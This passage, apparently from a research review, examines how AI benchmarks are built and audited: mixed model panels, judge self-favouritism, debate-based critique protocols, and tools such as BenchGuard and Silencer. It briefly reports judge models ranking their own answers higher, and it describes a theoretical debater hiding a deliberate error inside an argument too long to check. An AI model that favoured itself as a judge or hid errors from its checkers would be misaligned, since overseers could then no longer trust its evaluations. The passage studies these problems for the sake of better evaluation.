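Yong and colleagues use several models to reduce "the hidden biases introduced by a single LLM". The models that wrote and revised their questions include Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Han and colleagues use several models so that "no single family's blind spot goes unchecked". Neither team compares its mixed panel with a single model doing the same work, so neither has tested whether using several models has the intended effect.

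The claims also differ slightly. A blind spot is a fault that one reviewer misses and a second may notice, but a bias in the choice of topics or phrasing may not look like a fault to anyone. If Llama writes a question and Qwen reviews it, Qwen might correct the answer key but leave Llama's choice of topic alone. Yong and colleagues do not say which model took which role, so it is hard to know how much the models were mixed.

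Both named models also took the finished test. Among 29 models, Qwen 2.5 72B came second, two other Qwen models came third and fourth, and Llama 3.1 70B came fifth. These were strong models at the time, and GPT-4o still beat them, so the ranking is not evidence of self-bias, though it doesn't rule it out.

A direct experiment would build three versions of MotiveBench from the same scenarios, with Llama filling every role in one, Qwen in another, and both sharing the work in the third. The researchers could test whether mixing models reduces wrong items by counting the answer keys that annotators rejected in each version before anyone corrected them. They could also test whether mixing reduces self-bias by comparing Llama's and Qwen's scores on each version with those of unrelated models, using the method from *Silencer*.

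Skill-Use reports even less about its review process. Han and colleagues do not name the reviewing models, so readers cannot tell whether any of the eight tested models helped decide which requirements counted. They also do not report how many tasks the reviewers changed or how many they discarded.

They do name GPT-5.4 as the judge for requirements too complex for an automatic check, and one of the tested models is GPT-5.5. The researchers use the same judge for every agent to avoid family bias, but that judge can still favour its own family each time. GPT-5.5 came first in Claude Code with a score of 0.613, against 0.599 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.7. The aggregator must issue a warning if the judge controls more than 30% of the score. At 30%, a preference of about five percentage points on the judged requirements would account for GPT-5.5's lead. There is no evidence that GPT-5.4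 has such a preference, and GPT-5.5 came only third in Codex, the other agent program, with the same judge. Still, a judge from an untested family would have been safer.

### Two people check what the review agent accepts

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) give people the final decision on every task in *Continual Learning Exam*, which tests whether agents improve with experience over a series of work assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, each with five levels, and a single review agent checked the drafts.

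The agent follows review instructions that people wrote and refined over several rounds. It checks whether the input files are authentic, whether the task gives away its answer, and whether a grader can verify each point in the rubric. It also attempts the task through the same interface that the tested agents will use, which can expose a missing file or a broken step. It then gives one of five verdicts, from Strong Accept to Reject, and suggests revisions.

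A draft needs at least an Accept from the agent to go further. Two randomly chosen people then review the whole task independently, and if either objects, it goes back to its author. These reviewers can catch a draft that the agent wrongly accepted. If the agent wrongly objects, the author loses time and may make an unnecessary change, because the human reviewers see only drafts that the agent has accepted.

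Since people write the tasks, the review agent's model has less influence on topics and phrasing than a generator would. It can still affect difficulty, because it checks whether each task is challenging enough. If that model or a closely related one is also tested, it could be at a disadvantage like the one that affects filter models. Zhao and colleagues do not name the model.

They also do not report how many drafts the agent sent back, or how often the human reviewers rejected a task it had accepted. The human rejection rate would be especially useful, because other builders could use it to estimate how many bad tasks would get through if they relied on the agent alone.

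## Critique-Resilient Benchmarking: models dispute whether a question and its answer are sound

Reviewers for *Continual Learning Exam* have to understand a whole task before they can approve it, which stops working once the questions are too hard for them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for that situation in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A model writes a question and answers it, other models look for specific faults, and people decide only whether a particular alleged fault is real. A human reviewer may be unable to confirm that a fifty-page proof is right, but can often check one allegedly false step.

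The procedure has no answer key in the usual sense. An answer counts as correct if no critic has shown an error in it.

### Three objections

A critic has to make one of three claims and support it with evidence that a judge can check from a short extract:

- **Incorrect.** The answer contains a specific error. The evidence might be a counterexample, a mistake in a particular line of algebra, or two statements that contradict each other.
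- **Ill-posed.** The question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete in a way that changes the answer. The critic might give two readings that lead to different answers, or point to an undefined term.
- **Unverifiable.** The answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it with reasonable effort. The critic has to identify the gap, such as a major claim with no justification.

The first draft of the pump problem would have drawn two of these objections. It was ill-posed because it had two readings with different answers, and its answer key was incorrect under both.

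### How a dispute runs

1. The author, meaning the model that generates the item, writes a question and a full answer. It criticises its own work and can revise it over up to five rounds.
2. All the other models examine the question and the author's answer. A single upheld objection of any kind removes the question. Marro and colleagues call this step the feasibility gate.
3. Every model except the author answers the questions that pass.
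4. The author examines each answer and either accepts it, in which case the answerer wins, or objects. If a model fails to answer, the author wins.
5. The critic and the defender debate the objection for up to five turns each. Either can concede early.
6. All the models outside the dispute vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and a split vote goes to a person, who reads the objection, the evidence and the debate.

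In one dispute, the answer confused the trace norm with the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The author pointed out the mistake and the answerer conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the objection. The sixth, GPT-3.5, ruled for the answerer, apparently because it took the concession as a successful defence. A person then had to settle the dispute, although both sides already agreed.

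The judges can also find that an answer is wrong but that the critic has misidentified the error. The objection then fails and the answerer wins. This rule discourages vague objections, but an answer can then count as correct even when the judges believe it is wrong.

### The scoring model

Each dispute produces a win for the answerer or the author, unless the researchers drop it because the question is faulty or nobody can resolve the objection. The software uses these results to estimate a strength for each answerer, a strength for each author, and a difficulty for each item. The probability that an answerer succeeds is

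P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

where β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's strength, and δ is how much harder the item is than that author's typical question.

Suppose an answerer has a strength of 1.5, the author has a strength of 0.5, and the item is slightly harder than usual for that author, with δ = 0.3. The difference is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, which gives the answerer a 67% chance of success. A weaker answerer, with a strength of −1, would have a 14% chance on the same item. If the author wrote an easier question, with δ = −1, the first answerer's chance would rise to 88%.

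This adjustment is necessary because the models do not all answer the same questions. No model answers the questions it wrote, so a model that writes hard questions gets an easier test than the others, and raw percentages would favour it.

Author strength combines the ability to write hard questions with the ability to find errors in answers. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed an error, and the results don't show which. Marro and colleagues therefore warn against treating author strength as a general ability. Across the eight models they tested, the rank correlation between author strength and answerer strength was 0.69.

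### Which questions passed the gate

The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The researchers planned for each to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and for the seven other models to answer every question, for a total of 2,464 answers. An author whose question failed could try again, up to five attempts per area. In the end, 271 questions passed, to which the models gave 1,819 answers, and 81 places stayed empty:

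| Author | Areas with a question that passed (of 44) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 |
| Phi-4 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 |

In 80 of the 81 failures, the model that wrote the question had approved it before another model successfully challenged it. GPT-3.5 approved its own questions in 43 areas, and only 8 of those questions survived review by the other models. This is good evidence that self-review alone was inadequate for the weaker models. Whether they needed several reviewers is less clear, because the panel included four much stronger models, and any one of those might have found most of the faults. Marro and colleagues do not compare the panel with a single strong reviewer.

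Repeated attempts could let bad questions through. If the critics missed a fifth of faulty drafts, a model that wrote only faulty drafts would still get one past them within five attempts about 67% of the time. GPT-3.5's results suggest that the critics missed far fewer. Even if all its drafts were faulty, a success rate of 8 in 44 over five attempts would mean the critics missed only about 4% of them. Subtler faults in the strong models' questions may be harder to catch. The researchers do not report how many attempts the strong models needed, or how many sound questions the gate rejected.

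The gate also changes each model's share of the test. The four strongest models wrote half of the planned questions but 65% of those that passed, so their choice of topics and phrasing has more influence than equal quotas would give them.

None of the three objections covers shallow questions, so a critic can't remove a question on the grounds that other models may have memorised the answer. GPT-5.2's sample question asks for standard facts about a well-known transformation of the torus, and GPT-4o's asks for a textbook proof about Lie groups. The scoring model gives a question low difficulty if every model answers it, so easy questions do little harm. But if only the stronger models remember the answer, the question looks like a good test of reasoning.

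### Keeping authors and parties out

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking removes the main source of self-bias that *Silencer* identified, in which a model repeats the mistakes in its own answer keys. The model that writes a question also answers it, and that answer helps decide whether the question enters the test, but the model gets no credit for it. No one grades the other models against that answer either, so a wrong answer that passes this check does not automatically cause correct answers to be marked wrong. It could still lead the question-writing model to dispute a correct answer, and the judges would then have to recognize that the objection is wrong.

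Excluding a question's author does not exclude other models from the same developer. GPT-5.2 was given 227 questions by other models, 45 of them from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are also OpenAI models. These models could also judge one another's disputes. Marro and colleagues do not report whether models did better on questions from their own developer's models, so any such advantage would be hidden in the scores.

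The two parties to a dispute do not vote on it, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) supports this rule. In that study, eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions along with their own. Each judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the effect, so hiding the names would probably not remove it. Judges in Marro and colleagues' procedure rule on one specific claim instead of ranking whole answers, which may leave less room for favouritism.

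A large enough panel may be reliable even if some of its votes are biased. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had six models rank a set of answers that included their own. The rank a model gave itself agreed only weakly with human preferences, but the consensus of all six rankings stayed close to those preferences even when it included the self-judgments. All six models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the result is little evidence about favouritism within model families. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a single dissent sends the case to a person, so letting the disputing models vote would probably cause more unnecessary referrals than wrong verdicts.

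*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies only half of this separation. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted those written by the other 18. If any model's answer differed from the key, GPT-5.4 examined the problem and all the proposed answers, and could discard the problem or replace the key with another answer. It discarded 11 of the 570 problems, a far smaller share than the feasibility gate removed, but most of the models that wrote them were also far stronger than GPT-3.5 or Phi-4.

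GPT-5.4 was also a contestant, so it could rule on problems it had written or choose between its own answer and a rival's. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. They chose different answers to only two of the problems that both kept, and each model was wrong once. Any favouritism was therefore probably small, although Gemini was a contestant too. If every solver repeats the author's mistake on a problem, that problem never reaches the checker.

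### Agreement with other tests and with people

Marro and colleagues compared their answerer scores with results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The rank correlation was 0.851, and it was slightly lower for two other competitions. But on AIME, four of the eight models scored between 89% and 96%, and the other four scored between 6% and 20%. A test that separated these two groups but ordered the models at random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76 with AIME. Most of the agreement therefore comes from separating strong models from weak ones, which is much easier than ranking the top four.

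When the researchers fitted the statistical model to some of the questions and tested it on the rest, it correctly predicted 92.2% of the outcomes. Always predicting that the answerer would win would have been right 64.6% of the time. A better comparison is a rule that the four strong models always win and the four weak ones always lose, which would have been right about 80% of the time, judging by the published counts. The fitted model beats this rule too, so it captures more than the division into strong and weak models.

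The human work took about 90 hours. The adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They ruled on 186 disputes, or about half an hour each if the 90 hours cover all of them. Only 61 were part of the final results, and the rest came from earlier attempts and preliminary experiments.

The researchers also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models. The rankings barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the final adjudicator. On the project's website, Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that human mathematicians will be able to benchmark models more capable than themselves. This is weak evidence, because people had directly decided only 44 of the 1,897 results used for the scores, plus 17 disputes at the gate. Even poor decisions could hardly have reordered models that differ this much.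 Much of the mathematics was also standard material that GPT-3.5 had probably seen in training, whereas a future human adjudicator may have to rule on ideas that are new to everyone.

### How many wrong answers survived

The models did much better as critics than as answerers. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which is stronger than any of the eight models, as a substitute for the truth. Depending on the model, it agreed with 88% to 96% of critiques but judged 16% to 99% of answers correct. GPT-3.5 had the lowest share of correct answers, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

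The agreement figures may show only that critics rarely make false accusations. The researchers also report each critic's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its claimed errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that it finds). For all eight models, the F1 score is within about 0.001 of the score calculated with the agreement rate as precision and 100% as recall. This would happen if the researchers had left out the answers that critics accepted. The agreement rate would then not measure how many errors the critics missed.

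The researchers address this question by looking for surviving answers that contradict each other, since at least one of them must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models, and 14.5% to 18.3% when one came from GPT-3.5.

This probably understates the problem, because two answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other. The published counts give another rough estimate. About 62 of GPT-3.5's answers to the 271 questions survived, including answers to its own questions. GPT-5.4 judged 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct. If that rate applies to the same 271, only about 43 were correct, so at least 19 of the 62 survivors were wrong. The same calculation gives about 31 wrong answers among Llama 4 Maverick's 152 survivors. Some of the difference may be because GPT-5.4 applied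 a stricter standard than the critics, or because the rates cover a slightly different set of answers.

One likely reason is that answers get much less scrutiny than questions. Seven models challenge the author's own answer before a question is admitted, but only the author examines the answers that follow. Authors accepted 1,201 of 1,819 answers, and no judge saw those. When an author did object, the judges usually agreed, unanimously upholding 566 objections and rejecting 10.

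Letting every model attack every answer would probably catch more errors, though it would require more model calls. The benefit also depends on how much the critics' mistakes overlap, because an error they all share would go undetected no matter how many critics there were. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel can be worth far fewer votes than it has members.

### Errors that look like good mathematics

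When a proof is hard to check, the failure of critics to find an error is weaker evidence that it is correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. They compared the marks that models and experts gave to 48 of these altered solutions, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model scored 0.53 against the experts when it had no reference solution, which Marro and colleagues' critics also lack. Two experts scored 0.76 against each other. Choosing a mark from 0 to 7 is a different task from proving a single error, so these figures do not translate directly into a rate of missed errors, but they do show that models still have trouble judging how much is wrong with a plausible proof.

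*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested whether a model would accept false proofs. Ordinary review by a model found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The two it accepted contained false statements about unfamiliar mathematics, presented in a rigorous-looking form. The sample is very small, but a panel of critics could easily share this kind of error, because none of them would know the subject well enough to object.

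Sun then had the model write out a justification for every step. This version rejected all ten invalid proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one case, it did not accept that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted. A similarly strict critic in Marro and colleagues' procedure could call such a proof unverifiable, and the answerer would lose unless it could explain the convention in the debate. Stricter critics would therefore catch more wrong answers but might also defeat more correct ones.

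### Errors that nobody can locate

A critic may know that an answer is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which one debater splits an argument into many smaller claims, only one of which is false. Both debaters know that one is false, but finding it would require a computation neither can do, such as factoring a very large number. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, a critic's objection that the answer is incorrect would fail because the critic could not point to a specific error.

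The unverifiable objection is a partial defence, since the critic can say that nobody could check the argument with reasonable effort. But a correct argument may also take too long to check in the time available, so a judge who upholds the objection may be rejecting a sound answer. Marro and colleagues did not test answers in which a model had deliberately hidden an error.

The method also needs a subject in which a short extract can prove an answer wrong. Marro and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. They expect it to suit programming, where a critic can produce a failing test, but leave open whether it would work for ethics, creative writing or policy. The method would be hard to apply to many MotiveBench questions. A critic could argue that the country musician might just as well hold a charity concert as write a ballad, but no line in the scenario would prove either answer wrong.

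## Do reviewing models catch bad questions? BenchGuard, planted faults and student exams

Marro and colleagues showed that critics' objections usually held up, but they could not show how many errors the critics had missed. To measure that, researchers need to know which questions are bad without relying on the reviewing models. Some have planted faults in sound questions, and others have used corrections that experts made independently of the models. Most of these studies test one reviewing model at a time. The exception is BenchGuard, a tool whose developers also measured what several reviewers find between them.

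### Precision and recall

Suppose a builder has 1,000 draft items, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer flags 120:

| | Wrong items | Sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Accepted | 20 | 860 |

Recall is 80 / 100, or 80%, and precision is 80 / 120, or 67%. If the builder deletes every flagged item, 880 remain and 20 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the builder also loses 40 sound items.

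Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor guide. It is 94% for this reviewer, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 90% and catch nothing. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, ran into this when they compared model reviewers with human labels on 19 rules for writing clear multiple-choice questions. On student exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 85.9% of the time, while approving everything would have scored 92.5%. (BenchMarker checks questions and is a different system from BenchMaker, which writes them.)

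### Planted faults in school questions

Researchers who plant a fault in a sound question know exactly what a reviewer should find. Degiovanni, Morales and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Robust LLM-as-a-Judge Validators for Assessing the Quality of Educational Exams*, a joint project of the Luxembourg research institute LIST and the testing company OAT. They took questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school questions on science, language and social studies. For one test, they marked a wrong option as correct. For another, they changed the grade labels, so that primary-school questions were labelled grade 12 and secondary-school questions were labelled grade 1.

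Seventeen models checked the items, each working alone. A wrong grade should fail four of the checks: difficulty, scope (whether the question suits the learning goal), background (whether pupils know enough to attempt it) and workload. These are the percentages of planted faults that five of the models caught:

| Model | Wrong key | Grade: difficulty | Grade: scope | Grade: background | Grade: workload |
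|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 95 | 53 | 22 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 88 | 68 | 40 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 80 | 66 | 4 | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 53 | 41 | 41 | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 40 | 23 | 0 | 4 | 17 |

Llama 3.3 found 92% of the wrong keys with almost no false alarms, while four of the 17 models found fewer than a fifth. Newer models would probably do better, but the task was easier than reviewing a model's draft. The prompt could include a lesson and a worked solution, and the researchers describe changing only the marked answer, so a reviewer may only have had to notice that the solution led to a different option. In a model's own draft, a generator that adds the two rates in the pump problem will usually add them in its solution too, so the solution will match the marked answer.

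The reported precision also depends on how many of the items are bad. GPT-4o wrongly failed about 6% of the original questions on correctness, and its precision of 93% fits a test in which half the items are altered. In the earlier example, where only 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, the same model would catch 85 of them but also flag 54 sound ones, for a precision of 61%. Rejecting every item that fails any check would be worse still, because GPT-4o failed the original questions on an average of 0.8 of its 14 checks, most often for overly long wording.

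The difficulty check accounted for most detections of wrong grade levels. The other three checks require knowledge of what a curriculum covers, which the prompt did not explain. The planted changes were extreme, and Degiovanni and colleagues have not yet tested grade levels that are wrong by only a year or two.

OAT's *Community update*, a forum post about the project, describes the results differently. It reports that panels of several models scored above 90% on correctness and difficulty, on a measure where zero means chance. It also reports that only about 5% of changed grades were caught by any model. That is hard to reconcile with the published difficulty results, in which Llama 3.1 70B alone caught 97%. The forum figure may come from earlier prompts, since Degiovanni and colleagues found that their first versions did very badly on scope, background and workload. They improved the prompts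 mainly by using the exact phrase "Student Grade Level" in both the criteria and the description of the pupils. The published study describes combining models only as a plan, so the forum post is the only source for the claim about panels.

Neither planted fault makes a question unanswerable, and models do not always object to unanswerable questions. IEA (2025), the association behind the TIMSS school tests, excluded one such question from a study of model-written items. It asks for the largest number that can be added to 84 to get a multiple of 4, but there is no largest number. GPT-4o answered 4 and explained its answer. It had been prompted to give an answer and a suitable school level, not to look for faults, so this is a reason to ask reviewers directly whether an answer exists.

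### BenchGuard and faults that people had missed

Real faults are often less clear-cut than planted ones, especially in tests for agents, where an item includes several files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which compares those files. A model receives the instruction, the reference solution, the scoring program and the description of the software environment in a single prompt. It checks each in turn, merges findings that one correction would fix, and reports the resulting list with line numbers, a severity and a confidence for each finding. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. Five models each ran the audits without seeing the others' findings.

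The first audit covered ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. It found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. One instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another asked for molecules in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the scoring program searched for ordinary drug names, so it would have rejected a correct answer.

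Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects exactly, and each of the other four models found 7. Together the five models found 11, at a cost of $22.72. When Tu and colleagues added programs that agents had written for the tasks, they found all 12.

This near-perfect recall is measured against a list that contains only the defects the audit discovered. If the 102 tasks had 30 defects and every model overlooked the same 18, true recall would be 40% and the published figures would be identical. The audit also doesn't give the models' precision, because the researchers compared findings with the list only on tasks that had a confirmed defect. It does show that models can find serious faults that remain after several rounds of human review.

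BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test. Experts had separately re-examined 50 of the tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues and counted how many the models found. A partial match means the model identified the right area but not the exact fault.

| Reviewer | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial | Findings to read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
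| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |
| At least two | 15 | 23 | not given | $14.38 |
| At least three | 11 | 21 | not given | $14.38 |

The gain from combining models depends on the rule for accepting their findings. Accepting a finding from any model raised exact recall from 54% to 83%. A majority vote found only 11 issues, fewer than Opus alone, because it discarded the many useful findings that came from only one or two models.

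Even under the most generous rule, the five models together overlooked four issues. They would have overlooked about one if each model's misses had been independent of the others'. Some issues were probably hard for all of them. For example, no model noticed that "frequency ratio" had two possible meanings in one task. Tu and colleagues do not compare the five models with repeated runs of one model, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

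Partial matches may matter more to a builder who has people to follow up on them. Gemini 3.0 Flash pointed to the right area for 23 issues, as many as all five models combined. It cost 53 cents and produced less than a third as many findings to read.

Precision was much lower than recall. Of the 383 findings, 111 matched an expert issue at least partly. Tu and colleagues reviewed the other 272 in under an hour and judged that 24 were strong signs of a real fault, covering five separate problems. In total, about 35% of the findings pointed to a known or likely fault. Many of the others were minor warnings or matters of scientific judgement. That is tolerable if a person reads the list, but deleting every flagged task automatically would lose many usable ones.

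The experts' list is incomplete, so comparing the models against it may understate what they found. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. The list also includes few wrong answer keys. Twenty-one of its 24 issues are instructions with missing or ambiguous details, so the 83% mainly shows how well the models catch unclear questions.

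### Flagging items from the pattern of answers

A builder can also look for faults by analysing models' answers, without having anyone read the questions first. If a test measures one ability, models that do well overall should be more likely to answer each item correctly. When strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the answers of 40 to 91 models per benchmark to measure how closely success on each item correlated with success on the others. They ranked the items by how badly each fitted the expected pattern, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks.

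The experts confirmed faults in 84% of these items on one benchmark and in a smaller share on the other eight. These figures measure precision among the top-ranked items, where it should be highest. They do not measure recall. An earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had identified 88 faulty items among the 997 in this study, so a list of 50 could include at most 57% of them. The expert who followed the new ranking found 16 faulty items that the earlier revision had missed.

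Some of the faults were in the grading. For one GSM8K problem whose answer is 7 dollars, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who saw only the question and its answer key would have had no reason to object.

The method needs answers from many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It also depends on those models disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake as the answer key, the item looks easy. If stronger models have memorised more of the test than weaker ones, a memorised item fits the expected pattern very well, so the method is poorly suited to finding shallow items.

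Truong and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 to review 100 GSM8K items directly, giving it the answer key and several models' responses. They report 98% precision, but human inspection found only about 30 invalid items, and even with 30 correct flags, a single false one would lower precision to about 97%. The figure is probably the share of correct verdicts among all 100 items. About 28 of the invalid items had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key, so the result is very weak evidence of how well o1 detects wrong keys.

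### Exams in 91 college classes

Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, gave model-written questions to students. One model, o3-mini, did all the writing and reviewing. It wrote a question from the course materials, then labelled it good or bad in response to a second prompt. The software added the question and its label to the examples in the next writing prompt. Once 20 questions had passed, o3-mini checked their answer keys and difficulty again, and the ten hardest became the exam. The reviews changed later questions, but o3-mini did not rewrite rejected questions to address criticisms.

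In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these exams. In 20 statistics classes, 478 students answered questions that experts had written for an Advanced Placement practice exam, a test for American high-school students who want college credit. A common test at the start of the term put both groups on one scale of ability. The probability that a student with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

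where β is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones.

The model-written and expert questions were about equally good at separating stronger students from weaker ones. Average discrimination was 1.3 for the model-written questions and 1.2 for the expert ones, with an estimated difference of 0.09 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.25). The model-written questions were clearly easier, with an average difficulty of −0.45, compared with 0.35 for the expert questions. Students answered 60% of the model-written questions correctly and 39% of the expert ones.

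This is encouraging for model-written exams but weak evidence for the review process. The study did not test any questions that had skipped the review, so the first drafts might have done equally well. Classes did not receive their exams at random, and the expert questions covered only statistics while the others covered many subjects. The study also used the same model in every role, so it did not test the effect of mixing models.

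The statistics would also tend to obscure individual wrong keys. When a key is wrong, strong students should often do worse than weak ones, giving the question negative discrimination. The statistical model allows only positive values and pulls estimates for poorly measured questions towards the average. Each class that took a model-written exam had about 17 participants, whereas each expert question received about 200 answers. The fact that no model-written question fell into the lowest band of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the keys were correct.

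### Items that the reviewer rejected

A study that examines only the finished test can miss how many sound items the reviewer rejected. In the example with 1,000 items, experts who read the 880 accepted items would find 20 wrong ones but never see the 40 sound ones that were rejected. A much harsher reviewer might reject 90 wrong items and 460 sound ones. Of the 450 items left, 10 would be wrong. That error rate of 2.2% is about the same as with the first reviewer, even though more than half of the sound items are gone. Rejecting sound items can also change what the test measures. BenchMaker's developers found that a model rated harder mathematics problems as less sound, and a strict reviewer with that tendency would make a test easier.

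In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined the questions that their reviewing model rejected. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,264 questions from published chemistry papers, each asking which visible part of a molecule or reaction explains an observed effect. GPT-5.2 scored them from 1 to 5 on four qualities, accepted the 1,180 that averaged at least 4, and rejected the other 84.

Eight chemists then answered 600 of the accepted questions without seeing the source papers. At least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of them, and the key was the most popular option on 99.7%. This is good evidence that most of the keys are right, but it doesn't measure how many are wrong. The average chemist scored only 73.3%, and on about a third of the questions exactly five chemists chose the key. A majority of experts can also share a mistake, and few of them may recognise the correct key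 to a question outside most of their fields.

The chemists also rated 60 of the rejected questions without knowing the model's decision. They gave these an average of 3.68, compared with 4.53 for the accepted ones, and the model's own average for the rejected questions was also 3.68. Its rejections were therefore reasonable on the whole. Some of the 60 may still have been good questions, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many the experts would have kept. Any loss would be small here, because the model rejected only 6.6% of the drafts.

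### Finding shallow items

For about 77% of the rejected questions, GPT-5.2's lowest score was for whether a reader needs the picture of the molecule. A question that can be answered from the text alone is a poor test of reading chemical structures. The chemists agreed, giving the rejected questions 2.70 on this quality and the accepted ones 4.75. However, the model's scores for accepted questions also differed most from the chemists' on this quality, by 0.79 points on average. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the accepted questions without the pictures. The accuracy of three leading models fell from 74–79% to 20–25%, no better than guessing among four options.

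BenchMarker, by Balepur and colleagues, uses the same principle to find options that reveal the key. Three models from different developers try to answer each question from its options alone, as several answerers did with the revised pump question. A capable model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options and then answer it properly, so the models also guess the question, and a judge compares the guess with the original. If the models chose the key but guessed a different question, BenchMarker flags a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models answered 83% of the items correctly from the options alone, but only 6% of the items were still suspect after this comparison.

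GPT-5 as judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items, with precision and recall of roughly 75% each. Recall on a whole benchmark may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included many items that GPT-5 had already flagged. The labels record only whether the guessed question matched the real one, so they do not show that a flagged item is shallow, or that three answerers find more shallow items than one.

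Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 search online for a copy of each question to find those that models may have memorised. When it reported a copy, it was right 86% of the time, but it found only about 56% of the questions that people could find with ordinary search engines.

Fixing one kind of fault can introduce another. MMLU-Pro used models to write extra wrong options for MMLU questions, partly to make guessing harder. By BenchMarker's estimate, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one physics question, the correct answer was that the atomic number changes by "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. The percentages are rough because they rest on a model's judgments, but the physics question is clearly faulty.

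Models are therefore fairly good at finding wrong items when the prompt contains the evidence, such as an answer key that conflicts with a lesson or an instruction that conflicts with a scoring program. They are less reliable when the fault depends on something outside the prompt, such as a school curriculum or a specialist's definition. Trying to answer an item with the picture, the question or the skill document removed is a better test of whether it is shallow than a reviewer's opinion.

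## Silencer: measuring self-bias and reducing it by mixing seven generators

A test can still favour the model that wrote it after its wrong and shallow questions are removed. *Silencer* (Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measured this advantage and tried to reduce it by having seven models write questions, and reword and answer one another's. Unlike YourBench, MotiveBench and Skill-Use, it compared the mixed test with tests written by single models. All the questions are multiple-choice, so the results don't include the extra bias that Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found when a model also grades the answers.

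### What a self-bias of 0.103 means

With R for a model's accuracy divided by the reference models' average on the same test, the self-bias of model M is

B(M) = R(M on its own test) − R(M on a human-written test)

A test can favour the model that wrote it even if that model scores lower on it than on a human-written test. If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, the ratio is 66/60 = 1.10. If the model and the reference models all average 70% on a human-written test, the ratio there is 70/70 = 1.00. The model's self-bias is the difference, 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

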